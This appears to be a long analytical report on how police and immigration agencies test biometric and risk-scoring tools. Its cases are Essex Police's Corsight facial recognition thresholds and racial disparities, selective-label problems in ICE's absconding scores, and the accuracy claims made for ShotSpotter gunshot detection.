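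Essex Police's experience shows how hard this is in practice. The force has used a threshold of 55 throughout. After a false alert in October 2024, it replayed the footage at 40 and got four more alerts. Staff thought the faces matched but could not be certain. The live system had produced four correct alerts that day, so it may have missed as many wanted people as it found. The Cambridge researchers later advised that the force could safely lower the threshold.

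The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, was more cautious. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports his advice that lowering the threshold to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications, which was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms. But the 0.23 figure only fits the test with 180,000 images. With 18,000 images, even lowering the threshold to 50 adds just 0.035 percentage points. In the example crowd, Taylor's figures mean about 200 extra false alerts for each extra person found with the 180,000-image list, but only about two with the lists of about 2,000 that Essex uses. There may still be good reasons to stay at 55, including fairness, but his comparison greatly overstates how many extra false alerts Essex would get for each extra person found.

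A threshold can't be copied from one product to another, because each algorithm has its own scale. Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex Police once justified a setting of "0.6 or above" with tests of NEC's software, which the force doesn't use.

### One false alert in 1,000

British police forces usually judge live facial recognition against a guideline in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022). It suggests that, "in most scenarios", false alerts should be no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras. The College presents this figure as a lesson from operational experience and leaves the acceptable level to the senior officer responsible, although Essex Police calls the figure a national requirement.

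A guideline of one false alert per 1,000 people permits many errors in a large crowd. Among 30,000 people, it allows 30 false alerts. If the system also finds 17.8 wanted people, only about 37% of its alerts are right. According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras on Kensington Park Road in London scanned an estimated 59,184 faces on 31 August and raised 43 alerts. The force recorded none as false, though it left one unconfirmed. The guideline would have allowed 59 false alerts that day, more than the total number of alerts raised.

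In the year when the Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts, the guideline would have allowed about 3,000. The software could produce 200 times as many false alerts and still meet the guideline. A force can't use a limit this loose to tell when something has gone wrong, so it needs a second limit much closer to its normal results.

The guideline also sets no minimum detection rate, so a system that never identified anyone would comply. The College warns forces against focusing too closely on the TPIR, because that can produce more false alerts than staff can manage. This is sensible advice about setting a threshold, but a system that finds nobody still exposes thousands of people to a search for no benefit.

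The College also says that the number of false alerts depends greatly on the number of faces and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. This is wrong for software that follows NIST's model, because doubling either one doubles the expected number of false alerts. A limit on false alerts per deployment would account for both and be easier for officers to understand.

### How many trials are enough

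A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). This is because a system with error rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of making no errors in n trials, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.

To show that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is below 1 in 1,000, an agency needs about 3,000 independent passes without a false alert. To show that it is below 1 in 57,000, the agency needs about 171,000. In July 2024 Essex Police tested its system on officers, recorded no false positives at a threshold of 0.45 and concluded that this setting was safe. If the officers had made 300 passes, the true FPIR could still have been 1%, ten times the guideline of 1 in 1,000. The force sensibly chose a higher threshold for live use.

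The rule also applies to misses. If 30 volunteers walk past and the system recognises all of them, it could still miss about 10% of people like them.

Repeated passes by the same person are not independent, because someone who resembles a stranger on the watchlist on one pass by the camera will probably resemble the same stranger on the next. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 401 people made 3,988 passes, about ten each. At threshold 55, three people accounted for all seven false alerts. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, was 0.13 percentage points, about double what 3,988 independent passes would give. Since precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials, those passes gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

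The 1 in 57,000 figure depends on three people's faces and an untested scaling rule. The main conclusion for short watchlists is still fairly safe. Even if the true FPIR were two standard errors higher, about 93% of alerts in the example crowd would be right. The laboratory had a good reason to use 180,000 images, because a long list produces more errors to count. With 1,800 images, it would probably have seen no false alerts and learned much less.

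### What counts as fair

An average error rate can be acceptable even when one group bears most of the errors. One view of fairness is that innocent people in every group should face the same chance of a false alert. Another is that wanted people in every group should face the same chance of detection. A third allows differences between groups, provided that no group's false alert rate exceeds a fixed limit. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

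The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how equal false positive rates can conflict with equal detection rates. It tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9, no group had any false positives, but the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the department has bought a replacement that police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups.

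Essex Police paused its facial recognition deployments after a Cambridge study found unequal detection rates by race. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the study used 188 actors and that the cameras were significantly more likely to recognise Black participants correctly. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, argued that a Black offender therefore had a greater chance of being identified.

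If cameras catch Black offenders more often than White ones, the law is enforced more heavily against one group, even when each arrest is justified. Police forces also use these systems to find missing people, where a lower detection rate directly harms the group that the software recognises less well. The National Physical Laboratory treats false alerts as generally a greater concern than unequal detection of this kind. These were also unevenly spread in the Cambridge study, where four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the sample was.

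The laboratory's 2026 test of the Essex software used a version of the fixed limit. A setting failed if the difference between groups was statistically significant and the highest FPIR for any group was above 0.1%. At threshold 45, with 180,000 images, the FPIR was 5.02% for Black women and 0.12% for White people. Scaling down to 18,000 images gives a rate of 0.5% for Black women, so the setting fails. With 1,800 images the rate is 0.05% and the setting passes, although Black women are still about 40 times as likely as White people to set off a false alert. The limit's main advantage is that it keeps the number of mistaken stops low, but it can allow a difference between groups that few people would call equal treatment.

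Requiring statistical significance also makes smaller tests easier to pass, because they are less likely to find a significant difference. The laboratory called the software equitable at threshold 55, but only three people set off false alerts, so the test had little chance of finding a disparity. It would be safer to require the agency to show that the upper end of each group's plausible range is below the limit. By my rough calculation from the published standard errors, threshold 55 would pass this stricter test with 1,800 images but fail it with 18,000.

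The Metropolitan Police also said an imbalance was not statistically significant when eight of its ten false alerts in a year involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force described the sample as very small. Even with so few alerts, a standard 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, so chance is a plausible explanation only if Black people made up about 44% or more of those walking past.

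The watchlist may explain part of such an imbalance. False matches tend to be more common between people of the same group, so a list with many young Black men will produce more false alerts for young Black men in the crowd. NIST's model accounts for this by multiplying the number of people from each group on the list by the false match rate between that group and the passer-by's group, then adding the results. The laboratory's test list was about one-third Asian, one-third Black and one-third White. Essex Police doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't tell how far the test's results for each group apply to its deployments.

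## Testing facial recognition from laboratory to street

Once an agency has set limits on errors, it needs a test that could show the system exceeding them. The results depend heavily on which test it chooses. In a US government test in 2022, software from Corsight, the Israeli company whose product Essex Police uses, correctly identified 99.8% of people, according to the force's equality assessment by Jennings. The National Physical Laboratory later measured a rate of 89%, and the Cambridge researchers measured 50.7%. The software versions and settings differed, and the tests also measured different things.

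### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for measuring how well biometric systems perform, distinguishes technology, scenario and operational tests.

| Kind of test | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Testers run stored images or video through the software | Which algorithm is better, and how often rare errors happen | The agency's own cameras, lighting and staff |
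| Scenario | Recruited people use a complete system at a site that imitates the real one | How well camera and software work together | The real crowd, and people who avoid the camera |
| Operational | The complete system runs at its real site, on the people who normally pass | What happens in actual use | Usually the misses |

Operational tests usually lack ground truth, so they can't measure how many people the system missed. British Transport Police's station trial scanned half a million faces at a cost of more than £320,000, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), but it yields no hit rate because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past. Testers can measure the hit rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

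The standard covers how to run and report a test but sets no pass mark. Jennings writes that Corsight's algorithm "has passed" part 1 of the standard, but a product with very poor accuracy could complete a test that conforms to it. The force also cites Corsight's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work, not how accurate its products are. The force's list of supporting assessments also includes a standard on medical images for 3D printing.

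### The American benchmarks

In the best-known technology tests, developers submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on large collections of photographs and publishes the results. This is a good way to compare products and count rare errors. But Tech Policy Press' *Why we shouldn't trust facial recognition's glowing test scores* argues that the near-perfect scores, which have helped justify police use around the world, don't carry over to real settings.

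When Essex Police was choosing a product, Corsight supplied NIST results from 2022 as evidence of fairness. Jennings reports that false matches ranged from 5 in 10,000 comparisons for White women to 11 in 10,000 for Black women. The assessment calls this gap of 6 in 10,000 a "bias differential" and says it was the lowest of any algorithm tested at the time.

The gap between two small rates is always small, so this figure is a poor measure of fairness. The ratio is more informative. Black women were 2.2 times as likely as White women to get a false match. The rates also come from one-to-one comparisons, as NIST confirmed in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a watchlist of 2,000 images would flag about 86% of innocent passers-by. The rates were therefore measured at a far looser setting than any street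 system could use.

NIST's public results also cover many more groups than the four in the assessment. When Computer Weekly checked them in May 2025, Corsight's algorithm had a false match rate 113 times higher for the worst-affected group than for the least-affected. Idemia's algorithm performed best, with a ratio of 5, and at least 21 algorithms did better than Corsight's. Corsight called the article partial and misleading but did not say which facts were wrong. Corsight had not submitted an algorithm to NIST since mid-2022, so the results may not describe the software now in use. The February 2026 edition of the force's assessment still contained the 0.0006 figure.

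The 99.8% result comes from a scenario test, the DHS Biometric Technology Rally of September 2022, in which volunteers walk through camera systems at a test site. Corsight's software scored above 99.3% for every skin tone group. These are "matching" rates, which count only people whose faces the cameras captured. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out to Computer Weekly that the test covered bias in correct identifications but not in false ones. Corsight later used the results to advertise itself as "#1", and DHS responded that it did not know what the claim referred to.

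A buyer can use benchmarks like these to rule out weak products, but the benchmarks are poor evidence of how often a van in Southend will spot a wanted person, because that also depends on the van's cameras, the weather and the age of the photographs.

### Two tests of Corsight on British streets

In *Equitability study* (2023), the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's NEC software on video shot in 2022. The 401 volunteers came from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. They joined the crowds at five live deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each time a volunteer walked past, staff scanned the barcode on their badge, so the testers knew who had passed and when.

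For the Corsight test, the laboratory ran the saved video through the software's Apollo 4 version. It left the rest of the crowd in the footage to give the software a realistic workload. A walk counted as a miss if the software never detected the volunteer's face. This was a technology test using street video. Essex Police's cameras, vans and officers played no part, although the force describes the test as assessing performance "in real‑world operational environments". The main advantage of reusing the footage is that police can compare two products on the same faces in the same light.

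In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Essex Police's own equipment. The force has published their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026). Wilding and Booth report that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. The walks produced 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. The correct answers were known, as in a scenario test, but the cameras, streets and weather were those of an operational test.

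### Why the hit rates differ

The laboratory's 89% and the Cambridge team's 50.7% are both for threshold 55, and the threshold has a fairly small effect. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 45 to 63 cut the hit rate by 11 percentage points, while the hit rate in Chelmsford was 39 points lower than on the 2022 footage. Essex Police's published reasoning concentrates on the threshold, but finding out what caused the 39-point drop could help the force much more.

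Reference photographs are one possible cause of the gap between the two tests. The laboratory used custody-style pictures taken on the day of the walk, in even light, with the person facing the camera and without glasses. A real watchlist contains pictures that may be years old, along with family snapshots of missing people. Jennings cites European research finding that failed matches become more likely when a picture of a child is more than five years old. Because the laboratory used same-day pictures, its 89% is almost certainly too high an estimate for wanted people. But photographs help to explain the gap only if the Cambridge actors had older or poorer ones.

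The laboratory's instructions to volunteers may also have helped the software. Volunteers had to walk through the zone of recognition and avoid bunching together or looking down at a phone as they approached the camera. They could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did. The Cambridge team aimed to reproduce a real deployment and studied whether covered faces explained differences between groups.

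Weather probably matters more. All five days in the 2022 footage were bright and sunny. Even so, the hit rate ranged from 84% on one Oxford Street day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a wider gap than chance would easily explain. In Chelmsford in February, the light is weaker and people wear hoods and scarves. The effect of these conditions can't be estimated from five sunny days, but it could be large.

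Another likely cause is capture, meaning how well the cameras photograph faces. After deployments stopped in August 2025, Corsight made the camera settings easier to manage, and the minimum size for a live face to be searched rose from 50 to 60 pixels, according to Jennings. The higher minimum should make each comparison more reliable, but it could also lower the hit rate because the software now ignores some faces it would previously have searched.

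The laboratory may have tested a later version of the software than the vans were running in February 2025, because Corsight changed its algorithm in response to the Cambridge results. If so, part of the gap reflects an improvement in the software. The counting method can also affect the rate. The laboratory counted repeated sightings of a person during one walk, including sightings by two cameras, as a single opportunity. *Framework implementing passive live facial recognition*, guidance from the US forensic standards body OSAC, also treats each person who passes as one opportunity. Scoring each camera separately would give a lower rate from the same events.

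None of these causes looks big enough to account for 39 points alone. Testers could separate them by changing one thing at a time. They could run video from Chelmsford through the laboratory's version of the software, then swap in same-day photographs, then repeat the walk in July. In November 2025, an ethics committee run by ecda, the county's data analytics centre, made the simpler suggestion that Essex Police talk to the two research teams together and try to find out why they disagreed (*Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

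Until somebody explains the gap, 50.7% is the better planning figure for Essex, because it comes from the force's own cameras in an Essex town. It may underestimate performance on a sunny day, but it may also overestimate performance on wanted people, because some of them hide their faces and the actors had no reason to.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at threshold 55. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

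With only seven false alerts, the test could hardly have met that standard. The published rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on half of her ten walks, and that a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. One of the 60 Black women therefore had a false alert, and none of the 168 White volunteers did. Those counts are compatible with equal risk, but also with a risk several times higher for Black women, since the 95% interval for the share of Black women who would have a false alert runs from nearly zero to about 9%.

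At lower thresholds there are more errors to count, and the difference becomes clear. All these rates are for the list of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | False alerts | Rate for all volunteers | Rate for Black women | Rate for White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 117 | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
| 45 | 48 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 21 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% |
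| 60 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% |

Black women have the highest rate in every row. The difference is statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55 and above. The disparity probably continues from 55 upwards, but the test produces too few errors there to detect it. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, says that the laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, but gives the fairness result only for 55 and 63.

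The table probably exaggerates the disparity for women in Essex. Half the images on the test watchlist were of women, but police watchlists are likely to be mostly men, and software tends to confuse people with others of the same sex. The force's lists are also about a hundredth as long, so all the rates would be far lower. At threshold 40, the rate for Black women would be about 0.1%.

The same problem affects the detection rates. At threshold 55 the software recognised 94.3% of passes by Black men and 86.5% of passes by White men. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and sex at once and found no significant variation. But the gap between those two groups is about three times its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors for each group. That would normally count as significant, even after a standard correction for picking the widest gap among 15 possible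 pairs. The day of the test may explain some of the gap, because more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, when the detection rate was highest for everyone.

The Cambridge study found a wider gap in the same direction. The detection rate for Black participants was 14.2 percentage points higher than for White participants and 9.5 points higher than for Asian participants, according to ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* (2026). Both studies found that the software recognised Black men best, although the press and the force have presented them as disagreeing about bias. They differ mainly on whether the gap was large enough to rule out chance. Together, they make it likely that the gap is real.

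The Cambridge study's evidence on false alerts is weaker. Four of the six false alerts involved Black people. If the six errors were independent, chance would produce at least four involving Black people about 3% of the time. But each actor walked past about 12 times, and repeated walks are not independent, so the pattern may be less surprising than that. According to Briefly, the researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". Jennings reports it as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification", a much stronger claim than six errors could support.

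Six false alerts in 2,251 observations is a rate of 0.27%, above the College of Policing's guideline of 0.1%. The Cambridge team examined several thresholds, so this may not be the rate at a threshold of 55. If it is, it is far higher than the laboratory's forecast of 1 in 57,000 for short watchlists, and the force needs to know why.

Researchers writing in Policing Insight argue that the systems used in Britain are no longer less accurate on non-white faces. This is true of Corsight's detection rates, but the laboratory's results for false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below are evidence against it.

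The Cambridge team also studied who appears on watchlists and whether deployments reduce crime. Big Brother Watch summarises the crime result as no noticeable impact during or after a deployment. Here too, the team detected no difference, but deployments last a few hours, and ordinary variation in recorded crime could easily hide a small effect. Still, a force that wants to justify the cameras as a deterrent needs evidence that they reduce crime, which this study did not provide. The case for the cameras in Essex therefore rests mainly on the people they help officers find. Jennings counts 120 arrests in 76 deployments, an average of fewer than two per deployment.

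### How Essex Police used the results

British police forces have a legal reason to test facial recognition for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, partly because the force had not properly considered whether its facial recognition could discriminate. The judges held that a public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know about possible discrimination, as Computer Weekly explains.

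Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024. Its evidence was the supplier's figures, its own two-day trial with officers, and a justification for its threshold taken from the test of NEC's software. In answer to a freedom of information request, the force confirmed that by 16 January 2025 it had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, told Computer Weekly that the equality assessment was a cut-and-paste exercise. The force replied that its contract obliged the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. The supplier's assurance is hard to accept as a substitute for the force's own testing, since the supplier has the most to lose from a bad result.

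Commissioning two independent studies was an improvement, and few forces have published as much. But the force had scanned well over a million faces before it had results from either study. A test walk by 188 actors takes days to organise, so the force could have done one before its first deployment.

The force also failed to test one of its fixes. After the false alert of October 2024, which the force blamed on a thumbnail image, Corsight changed the software to reject poor images. Jennings wrote that this would prevent a repeat. On 18 August 2025 an image of only 1.9 kilobytes got through and caused another false alert. The force would have found the fault in minutes if it had uploaded a few poor images on purpose.

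Two more false alerts followed within eight days, and the force stopped deployments on 26 August. Jennings links the pause to the three false alerts, while Essex Police elsewhere attributes it to the Cambridge findings on race. Both may have contributed. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

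During the pause, the force consulted Corsight, the ethics committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the force resumed deployments in April 2026, after deciding to keep the threshold at 55 despite the Cambridge team's advice to lower it.

That choice is cautious about false alerts but does nothing about unequal detection. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, the detection gap between Black and White men shrinks from about eight percentage points at threshold 55 to about five at 45. Lowering the threshold would make detection more equal, but Black women would face more of the extra false alerts. With watchlists of about 2,000, those extra alerts would be rare. The force could reasonably have decided either way, but it needed to say which inequality it was more willing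 to accept.

Instead, Essex Police says there is "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes" at 55. It relies partly on its own records, which showed no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. Those records can't show whether the cameras miss more White suspects than Black ones, which is the question the Cambridge study raised, because missed suspects never appear in them.

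The force's public explanation of the results also contains plain errors. Essex Police says on its website that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", which it equates with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The force has apparently combined the laboratory's rate for 180,000 images with its own forecast for a list of 1,800. The same page says 108,000 faces were scanned in 76 deployments, while the equality assessment gives 2,586,230. Both mistakes make the system look worse than it is, which suggests carelessness rather than spin.

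The page also wrongly attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality pictures, which makes the software look better than it was. Jennings describes only two of them that way, so a filter for small or blurred images would not have stopped every one of these alerts.

The 50.7% figure from the Chelmsford walk may no longer be accurate, because the algorithm and the minimum face sizes have changed since then. The ecda committee advised the force to plan regular tests. Repeating the walk with the current settings would be the most useful test, because the force could compare the result directly with the earlier figure.

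### Disguises, spoofs and morphed photographs

Ordinary accuracy tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the system. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged that some people in a real crowd do not show their faces, deliberately or by accident, but its test covered the faces that the software processed. Agencies need separate tests for deliberate deception, and the right test depends on what the deceiver is trying to achieve.

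Someone on a watchlist wants the system to miss them, so a disguise test measures how far the hit rate drops. Volunteers walk past once with uncovered faces and again with ordinary coverings such as hats, glasses, masks or heavy make-up. The people, cameras and light should be the same both times. Otherwise, the testers can't separate the effect of the disguise from other changes. An agency can publish an overall figure without listing which coverings worked best.

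An impostor at a passport gate may try to pass as somebody else by spoofing, which means presenting a copy of a face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. Testers measure the share of spoofs that the system accepts and the share of honest travellers that it wrongly rejects as fakes. They have to report both, because a gate that rejected everybody would stop every spoof. A good result applies only to the kinds of spoof tested, so testers keep some kinds secret from the developer to see how well the system detects new ones.

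A morphed photograph blends the faces of two people. If it gets into a genuine passport, both of them may be able to use the document. A standard accuracy test won't reveal this weakness, because the software is working as designed when it finds that each person resembles the photograph. Testers need morphs and live photographs of both contributors, and they count how often both people match at the threshold the border gate uses in operation.

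Software that looks for morphs can examine the passport picture alone or compare it with a trusted photograph taken at the gate. Either way, false alarms are a serious obstacle because morphs are rare. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest travellers, an airport with 50,000 arrivals a day would send 500 of them to a desk, quite possibly without catching any morphs. Passport offices can avoid much of the problem by photographing applicants themselves, so that applicants cannot submit an altered picture.

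## Testing when the right answer is seldom known

A facial recognition test works because the testers know who walked past the camera. With many other tools, nobody learns the right answer for most cases. When the answer does come, it may come months later, and sometimes the agency's own response has changed it. If an officer puts an ankle monitor on someone with a high flight risk score and that person doesn't flee, the score may have been wrong or the monitor may have worked.

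### How misses disappear

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through an airport in a day and 100 of them carry contraband. Software flags 500 people, and officers search them all and catch 60 smugglers. The agency knows that 12% of its alerts were right, but it doesn't know about the other 40 smugglers, because officers searched nobody else. The software flagged every smuggler in the agency's records, so its hit rate looks like 100% when it is actually 60%. The records would look the same if there had been 400 smugglers and the software had missed 340.

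This is called the selective labels problem. A case gets a correct answer, or label, only if an earlier decision led somebody to check it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long called a similar problem verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from policing, child welfare, hiring and financial audits.

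De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that statistical corrections often fail even when the data include everything relevant. One reason is that a correction uses the travellers officers searched to estimate what similar, unsearched travellers were carrying. If officers never search elderly couples, the correction has no data from which to make that estimate. Correction is harder when officers act on things the database doesn't record, such as a traveller's sweating. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible results unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

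### Random checks

The most reliable remedy is to search a random sample of the travellers the software did not flag. In the example, officers could search one in ten of the 9,500 unflagged people. They would expect to find about four smugglers, which would suggest that the software missed about 40.

That estimate is rough because four finds are compatible with about 11 to 102 missed smugglers, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. Ten days of the same sampling would narrow the range to roughly 52% to 68%, but would take 9,500 searches. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly 1,600 hours, and almost all of them would inconvenience innocent people.

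An agency can do fewer searches by sampling unevenly. It might search one in five of the people who scored just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest, then count each find in the first group as five people and each find in the second as 50. This works as long as everybody has some chance of selection and the agency records that chance. A computer has to make the selection, because officers who skip families or pick people they dislike would bias the sample. The officers who search should not know which travellers the software flagged, or they may search those travellers' bags more thoroughly.

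The law limits where agencies can make random checks. US customs officers can search luggage at the border without suspicion. Inland, the Supreme Court held in *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) that police may not stop individual drivers at random just to check their papers. Intrusive checks are also hard to justify just to collect statistics, so an agency may have to settle for an X-ray of the bag or a closer look at the documents. Agencies can also test luggage screening with artificial threat images, for which they know the right answer, but they have no equivalent for testing predictions of whether a person will abscond.

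### ICE's Hurricane Score

ICE built its own model to score the risk of absconding from one to five and trained it on closed cases from the supervision programme, according to the *Hurricane Score* entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. Officers entered details of how ICE was managing the case and what the person had done. The entry also lists age and sex among the data.

The first thing to test in such a score is **calibration**, which means that predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 1,000 people a 20% risk of absconding, about 200 of them should abscond. A score of "5" can't be read as a risk until the agency publishes the absconding rate that goes with it. If 20% of people with a 5, the highest score, abscond, then 80% don't, and an officer ought to know that before tightening anyone's supervision. A model that gave everybody the average risk would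 be perfectly calibrated but useless, so testers also check how well the score separates those who abscond from those who don't.

Both checks need a reliable record of who absconded, but agencies usually have only a **proxy outcome**, a recorded event that stands in for the one they want to measure. A missed check-in is an obvious proxy for absconding, but people also miss check-ins because a phone breaks or a letter goes to an old address. A model trained on missed check-ins may learn to predict poverty or frequent moves, and a test against the same records would still show it performing well.

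Using closed cases to estimate risk is another possible source of error. Suppose 100 people join the programme. Ten abscond within a year, 40 reach the end of their cases and 50 are still waiting for a hearing. The absconding rate is 20% among closed cases but 10% so far among everyone who joined. If ICE did not adjust for this, its model could have overstated the risk.

The score can also affect the outcome by leading to closer supervision or detention. Close supervision may stop someone from absconding, which makes a correct high score look wrong. It also gives people more appointments to miss, and those missed appointments can seem to confirm a high score that was wrong. If someone is detained, the records can't show whether they would have absconded. If ICE trains the next version of the model on these records, its training data will partly reflect the effects of the previous version's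 scores.

ICE could have dealt with much of this by scoring a few thousand new cases, hiding the scores from officers and comparing the scores with what happened over the next two years. To separate the effect of supervision from the risk, it could have randomly assigned borderline cases to lighter or tighter supervision, within the range officers already considered acceptable.

If ICE did anything of the kind, it doesn't seem to have published the results. The inventory entry is marked "yes" for testing before deployment, impact assessment and monitoring, and lists the Chief AI Officer as the independent reviewer. It gives no absconding rate for any score, no error rates and no comparison with officers' unaided judgment. According to the entry, the law, operational limits or government guidance rule out an appeal, so people with a wrong score could not help ICE discover the error. ICE gave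 no public reason for retiring the tool. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop she guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

American courts have shown that more openness is possible. Some use the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. According to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, researchers have validated it on more than half a million cases nationally and again in several states. A study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, used 10,289 local cases. These studies have the problem of selective labels too, since a defendant in jail can't miss court, but outsiders can read them and debate how serious the problem is.

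From 2012, an older ICE tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommended whether to detain or release migrants after arrest. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) reports that it was supposed to reduce detention. According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the tool recommended release in only 0.6% of cases up to December 2013, and ICE later altered it to recommend detention every time. If officers follow a tool that always recommends detention, nobody is released, so no outcome can show that the tool was wrong.

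### Gunshot detection

Police check gunshot alerts by sending a patrol car to the scene, but officers often can't tell whether anyone fired a gun. The best-known gunshot detection system is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking. Its rooftop sensors locate a bang by comparing when the sound reaches each of them. Software classifies the sound, and a company employee has about a minute to confirm or reject the classification before police get an alert.

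The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined 940 gunshot alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and attributed 47 to other causes, such as firecrackers. They could not determine what caused the other 771. The share of correct alerts that month was therefore between 13% and 95%.

Confirmation rates have been similarly low in Chicago (Chicago Office of Inspector General, *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, 2021); Durham, North Carolina (Cook and Soliman, *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, 2024); and Detroit (Homeland Security News Wire, *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*).

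| City | Alerts | Share confirmed | What counted as confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | Physical evidence, video, victims, witnesses, arrests or 911 calls reporting a shooting |
| Chicago | 50,176 | 9% | Evidence of a gun-related crime |
| Durham, 2023 pilot | about 1,040 | 16% | Police confirmed gunfire |
| Detroit, 2018–2022 | 5,853 | 14% | Police recovered a firearm |

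The definitions differ too much to rank the cities. The Chicago rate also includes more than 8,000 alerts with no recorded outcome, counted as unconfirmed. Without them, it would be 11%.

In *Four Fact-Based Arguments Refuting Bogus and Dishonest Claims About ShotSpotter*, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, replies that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no shooting. He points out that shooters pick up casings, revolvers don't eject any, and officers may arrive after everyone has gone. This is a fair objection to calling 87% of New York's alerts false, but it also undermines the company's claim to be more than 90% accurate, because nobody knows whether most of the alerts were right. Clark cites the audio recordings as further evidence, but they aren't an independent check, because the company's reviewers had already used them to decide on the alert.

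Clark adds that most 911 calls about gunfire don't lead to physical evidence either. That was true in Durham, but police there confirmed about a third of the incidents that residents reported, twice the rate for ShotSpotter alerts. Callers can tell officers where to look, which may explain some of the difference. In Kansas City, ShotSpotter reports were 15% more likely than 911 calls to end up classified as "unfounded", according to a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice.

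Researchers sometimes misread these figures. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper about a gunshot dataset, gives ShotSpotter's "true positive rate" as 13%. That figure is the share of alerts that police confirmed, not the share of real shootings that the system detected.

New York's contract makes a similar mistake in the company's favour. It requires a 90% performance rate, which it defines as:

Alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

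The gunshot detection company's accuracy score counts every alert as a success, even if the noise was a firecracker. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five more, so it scored 78%. Another 165 alerts for firecrackers would have raised its score to 90%. The city should count only alerts for confirmed shootings as successes and set a separate limit on false alerts. The police objected that some alerts are confirmed as shootings only after further investigation, but they don't track how many. They could find out by updating each record after 90 days.

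#### Counting missed shootings

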